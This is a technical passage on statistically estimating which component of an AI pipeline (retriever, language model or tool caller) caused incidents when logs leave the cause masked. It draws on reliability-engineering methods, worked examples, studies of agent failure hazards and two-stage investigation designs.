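The intervals use the logarithm of each rate because the uncertainty around a small count is lopsided. They are still approximate. In simulations by Towell, the formula's variances and covariances were 3–5% off with 100 failures and less than 1% off with 1,000 or more. The tool caller's interval is the least reliable because it is based on only four identified incidents.

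These standard errors are calculated assuming symmetric masking, so the retriever's interval is much narrower than the one based on its bounds, which ran from 1.3 to 23.8. They also don't include any error from choosing the wrong method. With 60 incidents, the gap between the two estimates for the retriever (12.8 and 16.4) is smaller than the standard error, so it is easy to ignore. With 600 incidents in the same proportions, the estimates would be 128 and 164, a gap of 36, and the standard error of the first would be only about 15. The next section measures how large such errors can become.

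Masking can greatly reduce precision even when symmetry holds. Suppose the logs always rule out exactly one of the three components, leaving two in every candidate set. Towell shows that a direct formula then replaces the loop. A component's estimated count is the number of incidents in the two sets that contain it, minus the number in the set that does not. In the earlier example, where each pair of candidates accounted for 20 incidents, every component gets 20 + 20 − 20 = 20, although its bounds were 0 and 40. The standard error is 7.7 incidents, compared with 4.5 if every cause were known. The average squared error is three times as large, so the operator would need three times as many incidents for the same precision.

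This formula can produce a negative number. If the counts were 10 for "retriever or model", 10 for "retriever or tool caller" and 40 for "model or tool caller", the retriever's estimate would be 10 + 10 − 40 = −20. The usual fix is to set its rate to zero and estimate the others again, but the analyst should look for an explanation first. With symmetric masking and only two-member sets, each set should receive half of the failures of its two members, so no set should hold much more than half of all incidents. Here one set holds two-thirds of them, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

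### A data set with known answers

The 30 failures in Lin and colleagues' example are simulated, so we can compare the estimates with the true rates. The failures come from three components, each with a true rate of 1 per unit of time, observed for a total running time of 10.13.

| Candidate set | Failures |
|---|---|
| Component 1 only | 6 |
| Component 2 only | 6 |
| Component 3 only | 8 |
| 1 or 2 | 3 |
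| 1 or 3 | 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 3 |

The loop converges to 8.70, 10.02 and 11.28 failures for components 1, 2 and 3. Component 1's 8.70 is the sum of its 6 identified failures, 1.39 of the three that could belong to component 1 or 2, 0.44 of the one that could belong to component 1 or 3, and 0.87 of the three that could belong to any of the components. Dividing each total by 10.13 gives the rates.

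| Component | Bounds | Estimate | Standard error | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 to 1.28 | 0.859 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.59 to 1.48 | 0.989 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.79 to 1.48 | 1.114 | 0.36 | 1 |

All three estimates are within half a standard error of the truth. The standard errors are 33% to 38% of the estimates, well above the minimum of 20% that Lin and colleagues suggested. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 30 failures. Even if every cause were known, the standard errors would still be about 0.29 to 0.33. The estimates are therefore too noisy to rank the components or to identify component 3 as the worst.

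The bounds contain the true rates too, but with a different random sample a true rate of 1 could have fallen outside them.

Nobody had proved that the earlier iterative method always converged, so Lin and colleagues replaced it with a fourth-degree equation. For these data, the equation has two positive solutions, and only one of them makes all three rates positive. That solution agrees closely with the iterative answer.

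### When the data cannot separate two components

Suppose the retriever and the model could never be distinguished in the invented pipeline's logs. Every incident with one of them as a candidate would then have both. The counts would be 32 for "retriever or model", 4 for the tool caller and 24 for all three. The data would determine only the sum of the retriever's and the model's rates. The maximum likelihood estimates would be 53.3 incidents for the pair and 6.7 for the tool caller.

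The loop gives no warning when the data can't separate the components. Starting from equal rates, it settles at 26.7 incidents each for the retriever and the model. If the retriever starts with three times the model's rate, it settles at 40.0 and 13.3. If no log ruled out any component, the loop would return whatever split it started with. Running it from several starting points is therefore a quick way to detect the problem. The standard-error calculation also detects it, because the table has no inverse in that case.

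Towell gives a condition that an analyst can check before fitting a model. For every two components, at least one candidate set that can occur must contain one but not the other. When rates are constant, this condition is not enough. To check the further condition, the analyst can make a table with a row for each candidate set and a column for each component, entering one if the set contains the component and zero if it does not. The columns must be linearly independent, which means that no column can be built by adding multiples of the others.

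Suppose, for example, that a pipeline with an answer checker has 40 incidents, divided equally among four candidate sets: "retriever or model", "tool caller or checker", "retriever or tool caller", and "model or checker". For every pair of components, some set includes one but not the other, so the simpler condition holds. But ten incidents for each component fit the data exactly as well as 20 for the retriever, 20 for the checker and none for the other two. This is because raising the counts for the retriever and checker by the same amount, and lowering the other two counts by that amount, leaves the total for every set unchanged.

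The stricter condition always holds if reviewers identify each component on its own in at least some incidents. The invented pipeline meets this condition, though for the tool caller this depends on four incidents.

Towell suggests three remedies when two components cannot be separated. The analyst can merge them and report a single rate. This loses detail but adds no assumptions, and it is usually the best choice if one team repairs both. The analyst can assume that the two rates are equal, which makes sense for two copies of the same model behind a load balancer but not for a retriever and a model. Or the analyst can add a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the rates before seeing the data.

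### What a prior contributes

Bayesian methods combine a prior with the likelihood to give a *posterior* distribution, which describes beliefs after seeing the data. They always produce an answer, but when the data can't separate two components, the prior alone determines the split between them.

In the version of the pipeline where the retriever and the model are inseparable, the two together account for 53.3 incidents. An engineer who initially believes that the retriever causes a quarter of the pair's failures will attribute about 13 of them to it, while a colleague who believes it causes three-quarters will attribute about 40. With the usual priors (gamma distributions on a common scale), the posterior distribution of the retriever's share is identical to the prior, so even a million more incidents of the same kind would not change either engineer's estimate of that share. They would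 agree almost perfectly on the pair's total, which could make the whole analysis look better supported than it is.

A strong prior can dominate the estimate even when the data separate the components. Lin, Usher and Guess (1996), in *Bayes Estimation of Component-Reliability from Masked System-Life Data*, simulated 30 failures in a system with two components whose true average lifetimes were 12 and 15. They hid the cause of a growing share of the failures and estimated the lifetimes by both methods.

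| Masked failures | Maximum likelihood, component 1 | Maximum likelihood, component 2 | Posterior mean, component 1 | Posterior mean, component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 13.1 | 15.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| 4 of 30 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| 10 of 30 | 10.8 | 20.0 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| 14 of 30 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| 20 of 30 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 12.9 |

With 20 failures masked, maximum likelihood ranks the components in the wrong order, which is not surprising when only ten failures with known causes remain, four from one component and six from the other. The Bayesian estimates hardly move. Lin and colleagues take this consistency as a strength, but it arises because the data had so little influence on the estimates. The estimate for component 2 stays near 13 even when every cause is known and the data alone point to 15, because the prior allowed no value above 15 and put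 most of its weight below 14.

An analyst who uses a prior can test its influence by repeating the calculation with another reasonable prior. If the component rates change a lot, the analyst should report that they depend largely on the prior. For a pipeline, a defensible prior might come from the supplier's tests of the tool caller in isolation, although such tests miss faults that arise only after assembly.

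With real records and moderate masking, the two approaches can agree. *Analysis of reliability using masked system life data* compared an iterative maximum-likelihood method with a Bayesian one on about seven years of records from its 227 radar power supplies. The estimates were similar, though the Bayesian method may have done better for subassemblies that caused few of the failures. *Analysis of Reliability Using Real Masked System Life Data*, a dissertation that describes the same kind of comparison, explains how the data were masked. The database included reports of which parts had failed. The researcher hid some of these causes at random, at rates typical of field data, and compared the resulting estimates with those from the complete records.

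Such a test is useful because its estimates can be checked against the known causes. But hiding causes at random makes the masking symmetric, so the test supports the calculations without showing that real repair shops or incident reviewers mask failures symmetrically.

### Whether a long-running agent fails at a constant rate

The likelihood assumes that each component's rate is constant. For a pipeline that answers short requests, this mostly means that the components and the mix of requests stayed the same over the period. If they changed, the estimates are averages. For an agent that works for hours, the risk of failure may also change during a task. An operator can count exposure in hours and apply a rate measured on short tasks to long ones only if that risk is constant. Otherwise, a rate per hour holds only for tasks of the length on which it was measured.

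Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has roughly the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. The data came from the research organisation METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software, and recorded how long each took a human. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks and a quarter of the two-hour tasks. Ord's explanation is in effect a series system, in which a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

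The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

Ord changed position in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on a new analysis that fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The risk of failure is constant if the curve's shape parameter, k, is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Every model's value was below 1, which persuaded Ord that the risk falls as a task goes on.

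The fits also disagreed most at high reliability, where operators most need them. A Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve. Ord concluded that estimates at that level of reliability are deeply uncertain.

A curve of success against task length can fall in this way even if the risk within every task is constant. Suppose half of the tasks of any given length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes. The agent succeeds on 72% of 10-minute tasks, 56% of 20-minute tasks, 41% of 40-minute tasks and 37% of 50-minute tasks. If we read these figures as a single survival curve, the risk of failure seems to be 28% in the first 10 minutes but only 10% between minutes 40 and 50. The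 risk seems to fall because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Ord's 2025 paper had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

Zhao (2026) proved the footnote's point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In a standard model of how difficulty varies between tasks, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6. The risk within a task could be falling slowly, constant or rising, and the curve would look the same. Collecting more tasks would not show which is true. A similar problem arises when two components always appear together in candidate sets.

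Running each task more than once can help test whether the risk is constant. If it is, two 20-minute runs of a task expose the agent to as much risk as one 40-minute run of an equally difficult task. In the example above, the chance that both 20-minute runs succeed is 41%, the same as for the single 40-minute run. Zhao's test compares two curves, which show how the chance of succeeding twice and the chance of succeeding once change with task length. If the double-success curve matches the single-run curve at exactly twice the task length, the risk is constant. A match at less than twice the length suggests that the risk rises during a task, and a match at more than twice the length suggests that it falls.

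Zhao applied the test to METR's records of individual runs, which came in two overlapping releases. None of the models showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In the earlier release, the test pointed to a rising risk for the five strongest models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For this result, Zhao compared runs launched at different times, to avoid counting a shared outage as agreement between runs. In the later release, only five of the ten strongest models had enough such runs, and three of those five showed a rising risk. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that a human had been timed on, none of the ten showed a rising risk.

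The 2026 claim that the risk falls has lost its main support, but the evidence that it rises is not strong either. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent, that long tasks contain the same mix of difficulty as short ones, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. If a two-hour task is more than twice as demanding as a one-hour task, the test would show a rising risk even if the agent never got worse as it worked. Settling this would require experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

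Failed runs, however, seem to go wrong early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a language model to trace 95 failures back to their origin, and the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. If errors arose at a steady and fairly low rate, the median would be nearer to halfway. But failed runs often continue long after the error, sometimes because of it, which makes the error look early. For example, one agent sent its question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

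The estimate also depends on the unit of exposure. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished work. Between the shortest tasks (up to five minutes of human time) and the longest (two hours or more), the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The risk per hour of human work evidently differs greatly between the two fields, so a single hourly rate would be inaccurate for both.

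An operator of long-running agents can avoid assuming a constant rate by grouping tasks by type and length and estimating each group separately. This can also correct the estimated split between components. Suppose a pipeline with a retriever and a model has 100 incidents on short tasks, 50 from each component, and reviewers trace all of them. It has another 100 on long tasks, 10 from the retriever and 90 from the model, but most of the long logs are cut off, so reviewers trace only 2 retriever incidents and 18 model incidents. Masking is symmetric within each group. If the analyst pools the groups, the traced incidents are 52 from the retriever and 68 from the model, and the estimate for the retriever is 200 × 52/120, or about 87 incidents. Estimating each group separately gives the correct total of 50 + 10 = 60.

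## When some components' failures are harder to trace than others

Symmetric masking is doubtful in AI pipelines because some components' failures are easier to trace than others. When a tool returns an error code, the log identifies the tool caller. When the retriever returns the wrong documents, the only symptom may be a fluent wrong answer, which looks like a mistake by the language model. If reviewers trace a smaller share of the retriever's failures than of the model's, an estimate that assumes symmetry will be too low for the retriever.

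### Loud and quiet failures

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how often agents notice explicit and silent errors in the tools they use. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. Subtracting this false-alarm rate leaves 64.5 percentage points for explicit errors and 32.0 for wrong values, so by this measure the agents noticed wrong values about half as often.

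That ratio is only a rough guide for incident reviews, because an agent noticing a problem during a task is different from a reviewer tracing it afterwards. It is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for wrong values ran from 45.7% to 71.2%, which alone allows a ratio from about 0.3 to 0.7.

Both kinds of failure in this experiment came from tools, so an analyst can't assume that a tool caller's failures are easy to trace. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific tools and found 91 silent failures, which neither the user nor the agent would know about. Fifty-two arose in the outside service's programming interface and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects the service to the agent.

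How often reviewers trace a component's failures depends on its mix of loud and quiet failures. Suppose reviewers trace 91% of loud failures and 59% of quiet ones, and all of the retriever's failures are quiet. If 80% of the tool caller's failures are loud, reviewers trace 85% of the tool caller's failures overall, and a retriever failure is 0.69 times as likely to be traced as a tool caller failure. If only 20% are loud, that ratio is 0.90.

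How easily a failure can be traced also depends on the investigator, which may be a language model. *AgentHallu* (2026) tested how well different models find the step where an agent went wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on all three types of retrieval error, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was notably better at finding conflicts between tool calls that ran in parallel. An operator who switched from one model to the other could therefore see the mix of identified incidents change even if the pipeline stayed the same.

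### Correcting for unequal traceability

With two components, a single ratio, r = p₁/p₂, describes the difference in traceability. Here p₁ is the chance that reviewers identify a component 1 failure, and p₂ is the same chance for component 2.

If component 1 caused N₁ incidents, reviewers should identify about p₁N₁ of them. The analyst can therefore estimate N₁ as n₁/p₁, where n₁ is the number of identified incidents, and N₂ as n₂/p₂. Neither chance is known, but the ratio of the two estimates depends only on r:

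N₁/N₂ = (n₁/r) / n₂.

The two numbers must also add up to n, the total number of incidents. This gives

N₁ = n × (n₁/r) / (n₁/r + n₂).

In the invented pipeline, 32 incidents have candidate sets that contain only the retriever, only the language model, or both. Reviewers traced 6 to the retriever and 12 to the model, and the other 14 are masked between the two. The table shows the estimates for different values of r, with the retriever as component 1.

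| r | Retriever incidents | Model incidents | Share of retriever failures identified | Share of model failures identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 38% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 47% | 63% |
| 1.00 | 10.7 | 21.3 | 56% | 56% |
| 1.50 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 75% | 50% |
| 2.00 | 6.4 | 25.6 | 94% | 47% |
| 2.17 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 100% | 46% |

The row where r is 1 represents symmetric masking. With two components there is only one masked set, and when r is 1, both components' failures are equally likely to end up in it. When r is 0.3, the retriever caused all 14 masked incidents, and when r is 2.17, it caused none. Values outside this range are impossible because reviewers would have to identify more than 100% of one component's failures. In general, if m incidents are masked, r must lie between n₁/(n₁ + m) and (n₂ + m)/n₂.

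The usual point estimate of 10.7 is therefore one value between the bounds of 6 and 20. Reporting it alone rules out all the other values, while reporting only the bounds treats them all as possible. An analyst can compromise by using a partial range for r.

### Choosing a range for r

A defensible range for r depends on why evidence goes missing. In the invented pipeline, the 14 incidents are masked because the log lacked the retrieved documents. If the logging software loses documents at random, r is 1. If it saves documents only when the search engine gives them low relevance scores, the logs are most complete when the retriever fails, so r is above 1.

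Suppose the team finds that the software logs documents only after a search finishes. When a search times out, the retriever passes on whatever it has found so far, but the software logs nothing, so reviewers can never identify a retriever failure caused by a timeout. If timeouts cause a fraction f of the retriever's failures, and all other gaps in the logs are random, then r = 1 − f. Engineers who are confident that timeouts cause no more than half of the retriever's failures can defend a range of 0.5 to 1 for r.

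Over that range, the retriever's estimate is 10.7 to 16 incidents, or 5.3 to 8 per 100,000 requests. The bounds for the same 32 incidents were 3 to 10 per 100,000. The team could narrow the estimate further by investigating some of the masked incidents to measure r.

The range does not allow for chance, which is a larger source of uncertainty here because reviewers identified only 18 incidents. If r is 1, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the retriever's underlying share of such incidents is 16% to 57%. Letting r vary from 0.5 to 1 extends the upper end to 73%.

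The analyst can also work backwards from a decision. If a decision changes when the retriever's count reaches T, the value of r at which it changes is

r = n₁(n − T) / (n₂T).

Suppose the team wants to work first on whichever component caused more of the 32 incidents. The two caused equal numbers if T = 16, which corresponds to an r of 0.5. For any r from 0.5 to 1, the retriever caused no more incidents than the model, so the team can start with the model without a more precise estimate of r.

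Now suppose a new search engine is worth its price only if the retriever caused at least 12 of the incidents. The decision changes at r = 0.83, which is inside the range, so the estimates alone don't settle it. The purchase is worthwhile if timeouts cause more than about a sixth of the retriever's failures, and the team may be able to find out how common timeouts are from the search engine's own records.

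### Three or more components

With more components, a single ratio is not enough because each masked set can have its own pattern. Towell (2025), in *Relaxed Candidate Set Models for Masked Data in Series Systems*, gives the general form, which weights each component's rate by the chance that its failure leads to a given candidate set. In each pass of the estimation loop, the analyst splits each masked incident in proportion to rate times weight, instead of rate alone.

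Suppose that, in the invented pipeline's full 60 incidents, a retriever failure is twice as likely as another component's failure to end up in each masked set that includes both. The retriever's estimate then rises from 12.8 to 23.7 incidents, while the model's falls from 40.1 to 29.5 and the tool caller's from 7.1 to 6.8. If a retriever failure is instead half as likely to end up in those sets, the retriever's estimate falls to 8.4. The retriever's standard error under symmetric masking was only 4.9 incidents, so a confidence interval based on it would give little indication that the estimate could change by 10.9.

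Unequal weights can be useful if the analyst knows them. Suppose the retriever and the model always appear together in candidate sets, and the tool caller never fails. Reviewers clear the tool caller in 80% of retriever failures but only 30% of model failures. If they clear it in 55% of all incidents, the retriever must have caused half of them, even though no report separates it from the model. This estimate depends on accurate weights. If the 80% were really 70%, the retriever's share would be 62.5%.

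### Earlier work on dependent masking

Lin and Guess (1994) studied two-component systems in which masking depends on the true cause. Lin and colleagues describe the work as examining how different degrees of "proportional" dependence affect the maximum-likelihood estimate. In a proportional model, one component's chance of being masked is a fixed multiple of the other's. The same model applies to incident counts, but the multiple is easy to confuse with r. If retriever failures are twice as likely to be masked as model failures, the retriever's estimate for the 32 incidents is 14.9, and r is 0.57. If they are half as likely to be *identified*, the estimate is 16. An analyst who asks engineers for a ratio should say whether it compares the chances of being masked or of being identified.

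Guttman and colleagues took a Bayesian approach to the same problem, assuming that components fail at constant rates. Their model has four unknowns (two failure rates and two chances of masking), but for a given exposure the data provide only three counts: incidents traced to the first component, incidents traced to the second, and masked incidents. The remaining information has to come from the prior.

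The 32 incidents show how much the estimate depends on the prior. If the analyst gives a uniform prior between 0 and 1 to the retriever's share of incidents and to each component's chance of identification, the posterior probability that the retriever caused 6 + k of the incidents is proportional to 1/((7 + k)(27 − k)), for k from 0 to 14. Each of the 15 possible counts gets a probability between 6% and 9%. The average count is 12.5, but reporting it alone would mislead, because the distribution is so flat that the method gives little more than the bounds under these neutral priors.

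Rodrigues and colleagues fitted 172 hard-drive failures with and without the symmetry assumption and reported that the reliability curves overlapped, which seems to suggest that symmetry matters little. Their fitted values leave some room for doubt, because putting the averages into the Weibull formula gives the drives' magnetic parts a 24% chance of surviving four years with symmetry and 36% without it. The method also relies on failure times. The magnetic parts failed at a rate that rose steeply with age, while the electronics failed at a nearly constant rate, so a drive's age at failure was a clue to the cause. An operator who has only a count of incidents lacks that clue and cannot use this method.

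In Towell's simulations, wrongly assuming symmetry also did little harm, increasing the typical error by at most 9%. But the chance that a working component came under suspicion depended on how soon it would have failed, not on which component it was, so the simulations did not cover a case like a retriever whose failures are always hard to trace. The model used for comparison, which did not assume symmetry, was also biased. Even when masking was symmetric, it underestimated a true rate of 1 by 0.129 on average, while the simpler model was off by only 0.001. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that analysts can safely ignore unequal traceability.

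Bakoyannis and colleagues found much larger errors when the chance that a cause was missing depended on the cause itself. In their simulations, ignoring this dependence biased estimates of a risk factor's effect on one cause of failure by 14% to 49%. In the worst setting, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 75% of the time with 200 subjects but only 39% with 800, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias.

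### Robustness intervals

Bakoyannis and colleagues propose measuring how much cases with a missing cause would have to differ from cases with a known cause to overturn a result. They express the difference as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a given cause among cases where the cause is missing, divided by the odds among otherwise similar cases where it is known. A ratio of 1 means that the odds are the same in both groups. Experts cannot estimate the ratio from the data, so they either choose a plausible range or use the method to find the value at which the conclusion no longer holds.

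The search produces a *robustness interval*, the range of odds ratios over which an effect stays statistically significant. It starts at an odds ratio of 1 and widens the range equally in both directions on a logarithmic scale. At each step, it computes a confidence interval that covers the estimates for every ratio in the range, and it stops when that interval includes the value for no effect.

The paper applied this to 24,372 patients at 30 clinics in Kenya. Staff did not trace 11,823 of the patients who had stopped attending, so nobody knew whether they had died. The link between a low CD4 immune cell count and death stayed significant at every odds ratio tested, from 0.01 to 148. The link between disclosing one's HIV status and death was significant only at ratios between 0.46 and 2.17. The interval for the effect of sex on gaps in care was empty because the effect was not significant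 even at a ratio of 1.

These results compare patients, and such comparisons can be stable even when the estimated number of deaths is not. With odds ratios from 0.37 to 2.72, which the paper considers realistic, the estimated share of untraced patients who had died ranged from 10.0% to 37.2%, for a total of roughly 3,100 to 6,400 deaths including the 1,955 already known. Over the same range, the estimated reduction in the risk of death from 100 extra CD4 cells changed much less, from 41% to 32%. A component incident rate is more like the number of deaths than like the CD4 effect, so the stability of the medical findings doesn't show that an operator's estimated incident rate would be stable.

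The odds ratio is easy to apply to incident counts, although the rest of the method needs a detailed record of each case. Among the invented pipeline's 18 identified incidents, the odds that the retriever was responsible are 6 to 12, or 0.5. If the odds ratio is 2.72, the odds for the 14 masked incidents are 1.36, so the retriever caused about 8.1 of them, for a total of 14.1. If the odds ratio is 0.37, the total is 8.2.

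We can also compute a robustness interval for r. Suppose we want to test the conclusion that the model has a higher underlying rate than the retriever for these 32 incidents. With r = 1, the evidence is a split of 12 to 6. If the rates were equal, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 24% of the time. The interval is therefore empty, even though the estimates favour the model at every r above 0.5. With ten times as many incidents in the same proportions, the conclusion would be significant for any r above about 0.68. As the data grew in those proportions, that limit would fall towards 0.5 but not below it.

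### When the named cause is wrong

All of these corrections assume that the identified incidents have the right label, but labels from automated judges are often wrong. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), language models that read a failed run in one pass identified the right type of failure in 18% to 21% of cases, and a more structured method reached 42% to 46%. Choosing among many types of failure is harder than choosing among three components, so these figures can't be used as estimates of how accurately judges label components.

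*Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data* (Balanos, Yiannoutsos and colleagues, 2026) corrects recorded causes using error probabilities from a separate study. The data come from two HIV programmes in which clinics often recorded a death as a gap in care. In the larger programme, staff traced 4,238 of the 28,460 patients recorded as having a gap and found that 1,143 (27%) had died. The paper used these findings to correct the records of 3,886 patients in the other programme.

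Balanos and colleagues report that 29.6% of deaths were first recorded as gaps, but that figure includes only the deaths staff found by tracing 15% of the patients. If 27% of all 28,460 patients had died, the share would be about 74%. An operator who audits a sample of incident labels should likewise scale up the errors found before calculating how common they are.

The same correction works for counts. Let a be the chance that reviewers label a retriever failure correctly, and b the same chance for a model failure. If reviewers attribute R of n incidents to the retriever, the corrected number is

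(R − (1 − b)n) / (a + b − 1).

Suppose, contrary to earlier sections, that reviewers of the invented pipeline mislabel 20% of retriever failures as model failures but never make the opposite mistake. The 6 retriever labels among the 18 identified incidents then represent 6/0.8 = 7.5 retriever failures. With r = 1, the estimated number of retriever failures among all 32 incidents rises from 10.7 to 13.3.

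If the error probabilities come from another product or an earlier period, they may not apply to the present one. Balanos and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the odds of misclassification from 0.61 to 1.65 times their value in the outside study. The estimated effects of sex, age and CD4 count changed little, but the predicted risks of death and of a gap in care were somewhat sensitive. Applying the same range to the pipeline's 20% error rate gives rates of 13% to 29%, and the retriever's estimate then ranges from 12.3 to 15.1.

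The correction becomes unstable when labels are poor. If reviewers labelled each component's failures correctly only 60% of the time, the formula would divide by 0.2, multiplying any chance variation by five. For the 18 identified incidents, it would give (6 − 7.2)/0.2 = −6 retriever failures. Even if the retriever had caused none of the 18, reviewers with that error rate would blame it for about seven on average. A negative count means either that the assumed error rates are wrong or that there are too few incidents for the correction to work. The analyst should then use bounds that allow for wrong candidate sets.

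## Narrowing the range with sampled investigations and differing routes

Incident reports do not contain the data needed to correct for differences in how easily each component's failures can be traced. An operator can get that data by investigating some of the masked incidents until the responsible component is known. If the operator chooses those incidents at random, it can also use the results to estimate how the remaining masked incidents divide among the components.

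### The two-stage design

Reliability engineers call this a two-stage design. In *Survival with competing risks and masked causes of failures*, stage 1 is an immediate diagnosis of every failure. If it leaves more than one possible cause, the case is masked. In stage 2, a small sample of the masked cases gets a definitive diagnosis, such as an autopsy or a laboratory failure analysis.

Stage 2 estimates what Flehinger, Reiser and Yashchin, in *Inference about defects in the presence of masking*, call the *diagnostic probability*: the chance that a given component is responsible, given the candidate set. If investigators examine x(S) incidents with candidate set S and trace x(S, j) of them to component j, the estimate is x(S, j)/x(S). The estimated number of incidents caused by component j is then

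n({j}) + the sum of n(S) × x(S, j)/x(S) over every masked set S that contains j.

Craiu and Duchesne point out that when the data are counts from a single period, this simple formula is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, so the analyst does not need to iterate.

The formula assumes that the investigated incidents are a random sample of those with the same candidate set, although the share investigated can differ between sets. It does not require symmetric masking. If the choice of incidents also depends on another recorded feature, such as date or severity, the analyst must split the incidents that share a candidate set by that feature and apply the formula to each group separately. Yu (2010) considers the model without symmetry to be of little use unless the analyst has stage-2 data or prior information. Dewanji, Sankaran and colleagues (2012), in *Regression Analysis of Competing Risks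 Data with General Missing Pattern*, likewise note that estimating masking probabilities usually takes either secondary data or further modelling assumptions, and they cite a review that found the model-based estimates disappointing.

### Hard drives with two stages of diagnosis

Rodrigues and colleagues analysed hard-drive failures from a two-stage study, using data from *Parametric Modeling for Survival with Competing Risks and Masked Failure Causes* (2002). Craiu and Lee report in *Model Selection for the Competing-Risks Model With and Without Masking* that 172 of the study's 10,000 drives failed within four years. The possible causes were the electronics, the flight of the read head over the disc, and the magnetics of the head and disc. Stage 1 often left either two possible causes (electronics or magnetics) or all three.

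Craiu estimates in *Estimation and Model Selection for the Competing Risks Model* that stage 1 identified 28% of electronic failures, 54% of head-flight failures and only 12% of magnetic ones. Combining these shares with Craiu and Duchesne's estimated failure rates gives the approximate numbers below. The symmetric estimate uses only the stage-1 results.

| Cause | Identified at stage 1 | Scaled up to 172 | Symmetric estimate | Two-stage estimate |
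|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 15 | 66 | 87 | 53 |
| Head flight | 13 | 57 | 22 | 24 |
| Magnetics | 11 | 49 | 64 | 95 |

Both methods that use only stage 1 rank electronics as the most common cause. With stage 2, magnetics accounts for more than half of the failures.

Chance may explain part of the gap, since only 26 stage-1 diagnoses separate electronics from magnetics. Craiu and Duchesne tested the symmetry assumption on these data and rejected it, with a test statistic of 7.34 on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.025). However, their formula gives three degrees of freedom for these candidate sets, which raises p to about 0.06. The evidence against symmetry is weaker than they reported, but the two-stage estimate is valid whether or not symmetry holds.

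### Investigating half of the masked incidents

Suppose the operator of the invented pipeline randomly selects half of the incidents in each masked group. Investigators recover the missing documents and tool results from backups, rerun each request several times with corrections, and find the responsible component in all 19 cases.

| Candidate set | Incidents | Investigated | Retriever | Language model | Tool caller |
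|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever or language model | 14 | 7 | 5 | 2 | – |
| Language model or tool caller | 8 | 4 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Any of the three | 16 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The retriever now has 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 identified incidents. It may also have caused any of the 7 + 8 = 15 that are still masked, so its total is between 15 and 30. The estimate counts each investigated incident twice, once for itself and once for an incident that nobody investigated, which gives 6 + (2 × 5) + (2 × 4) = 24.

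| Component | Bounds before | Bounds after | Symmetric estimate | Weighted estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 6 to 36 | 15 to 30 | 12.8 | 24 | 2.8 |
| Language model | 12 to 50 | 20 to 39 | 40.1 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Tool caller | 4 to 28 | 6 to 18 | 7.1 | 8 | 2.0 |

The weighted estimates are equivalent to 12, 14 and 4 incidents per 100,000 requests. The bounds show that the model caused at least 20 of the 60 incidents and the tool caller at most 18, so the model caused more. Before the investigations, the bounds were too wide to rank any two components.

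To calculate the retriever's standard error, the analyst takes each masked group that includes it and computes

n(S)² × (1 − the share investigated) × p(1 − p)/(x(S) − 1),

where p is the share of investigated cases traced to the retriever. The result is 3.3 for the 14 incidents with two suspects and 4.6 for the 16 with three. The square root of their sum is 2.8.

This standard error covers only the uncertainty about which component caused each of these 60 incidents. The standard error for the retriever's underlying rate also includes chance variation in the number of incidents, which raises it to √(24 + 7.9), or 5.6 incidents, and gives a 95% interval of about 7.6 to 19 per 100,000 requests. Investigating the other 19 masked incidents would reduce it only to 4.9, so an operator who cares about the underlying rate might prefer to wait for more incidents.

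With random investigation, the operator can also narrow the range by collecting more data. With 600 incidents in the same proportions and half of the masked ones investigated, the retriever's bounds would be 150 and 300, just as wide in relative terms as before. The weighted estimate of the number of incidents it caused would be 240, with a 95% interval of about 224 to 256, which is narrower in relative terms than with fewer incidents.

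### Why the symmetric estimate was too low

The symmetric estimates for the retriever and the model, 12.8 and 40.1, both fall outside the new bounds. The estimation loop divided the masked incidents according to the components' estimated rates. It therefore assigned the retriever only 3.4 of the 14 incidents where the suspects were the retriever and the model, while the investigations suggest that the retriever caused about 10. Of the 16 incidents with three suspects, the loop again assigned the retriever 3.4, compared with about 8 based on the investigations.

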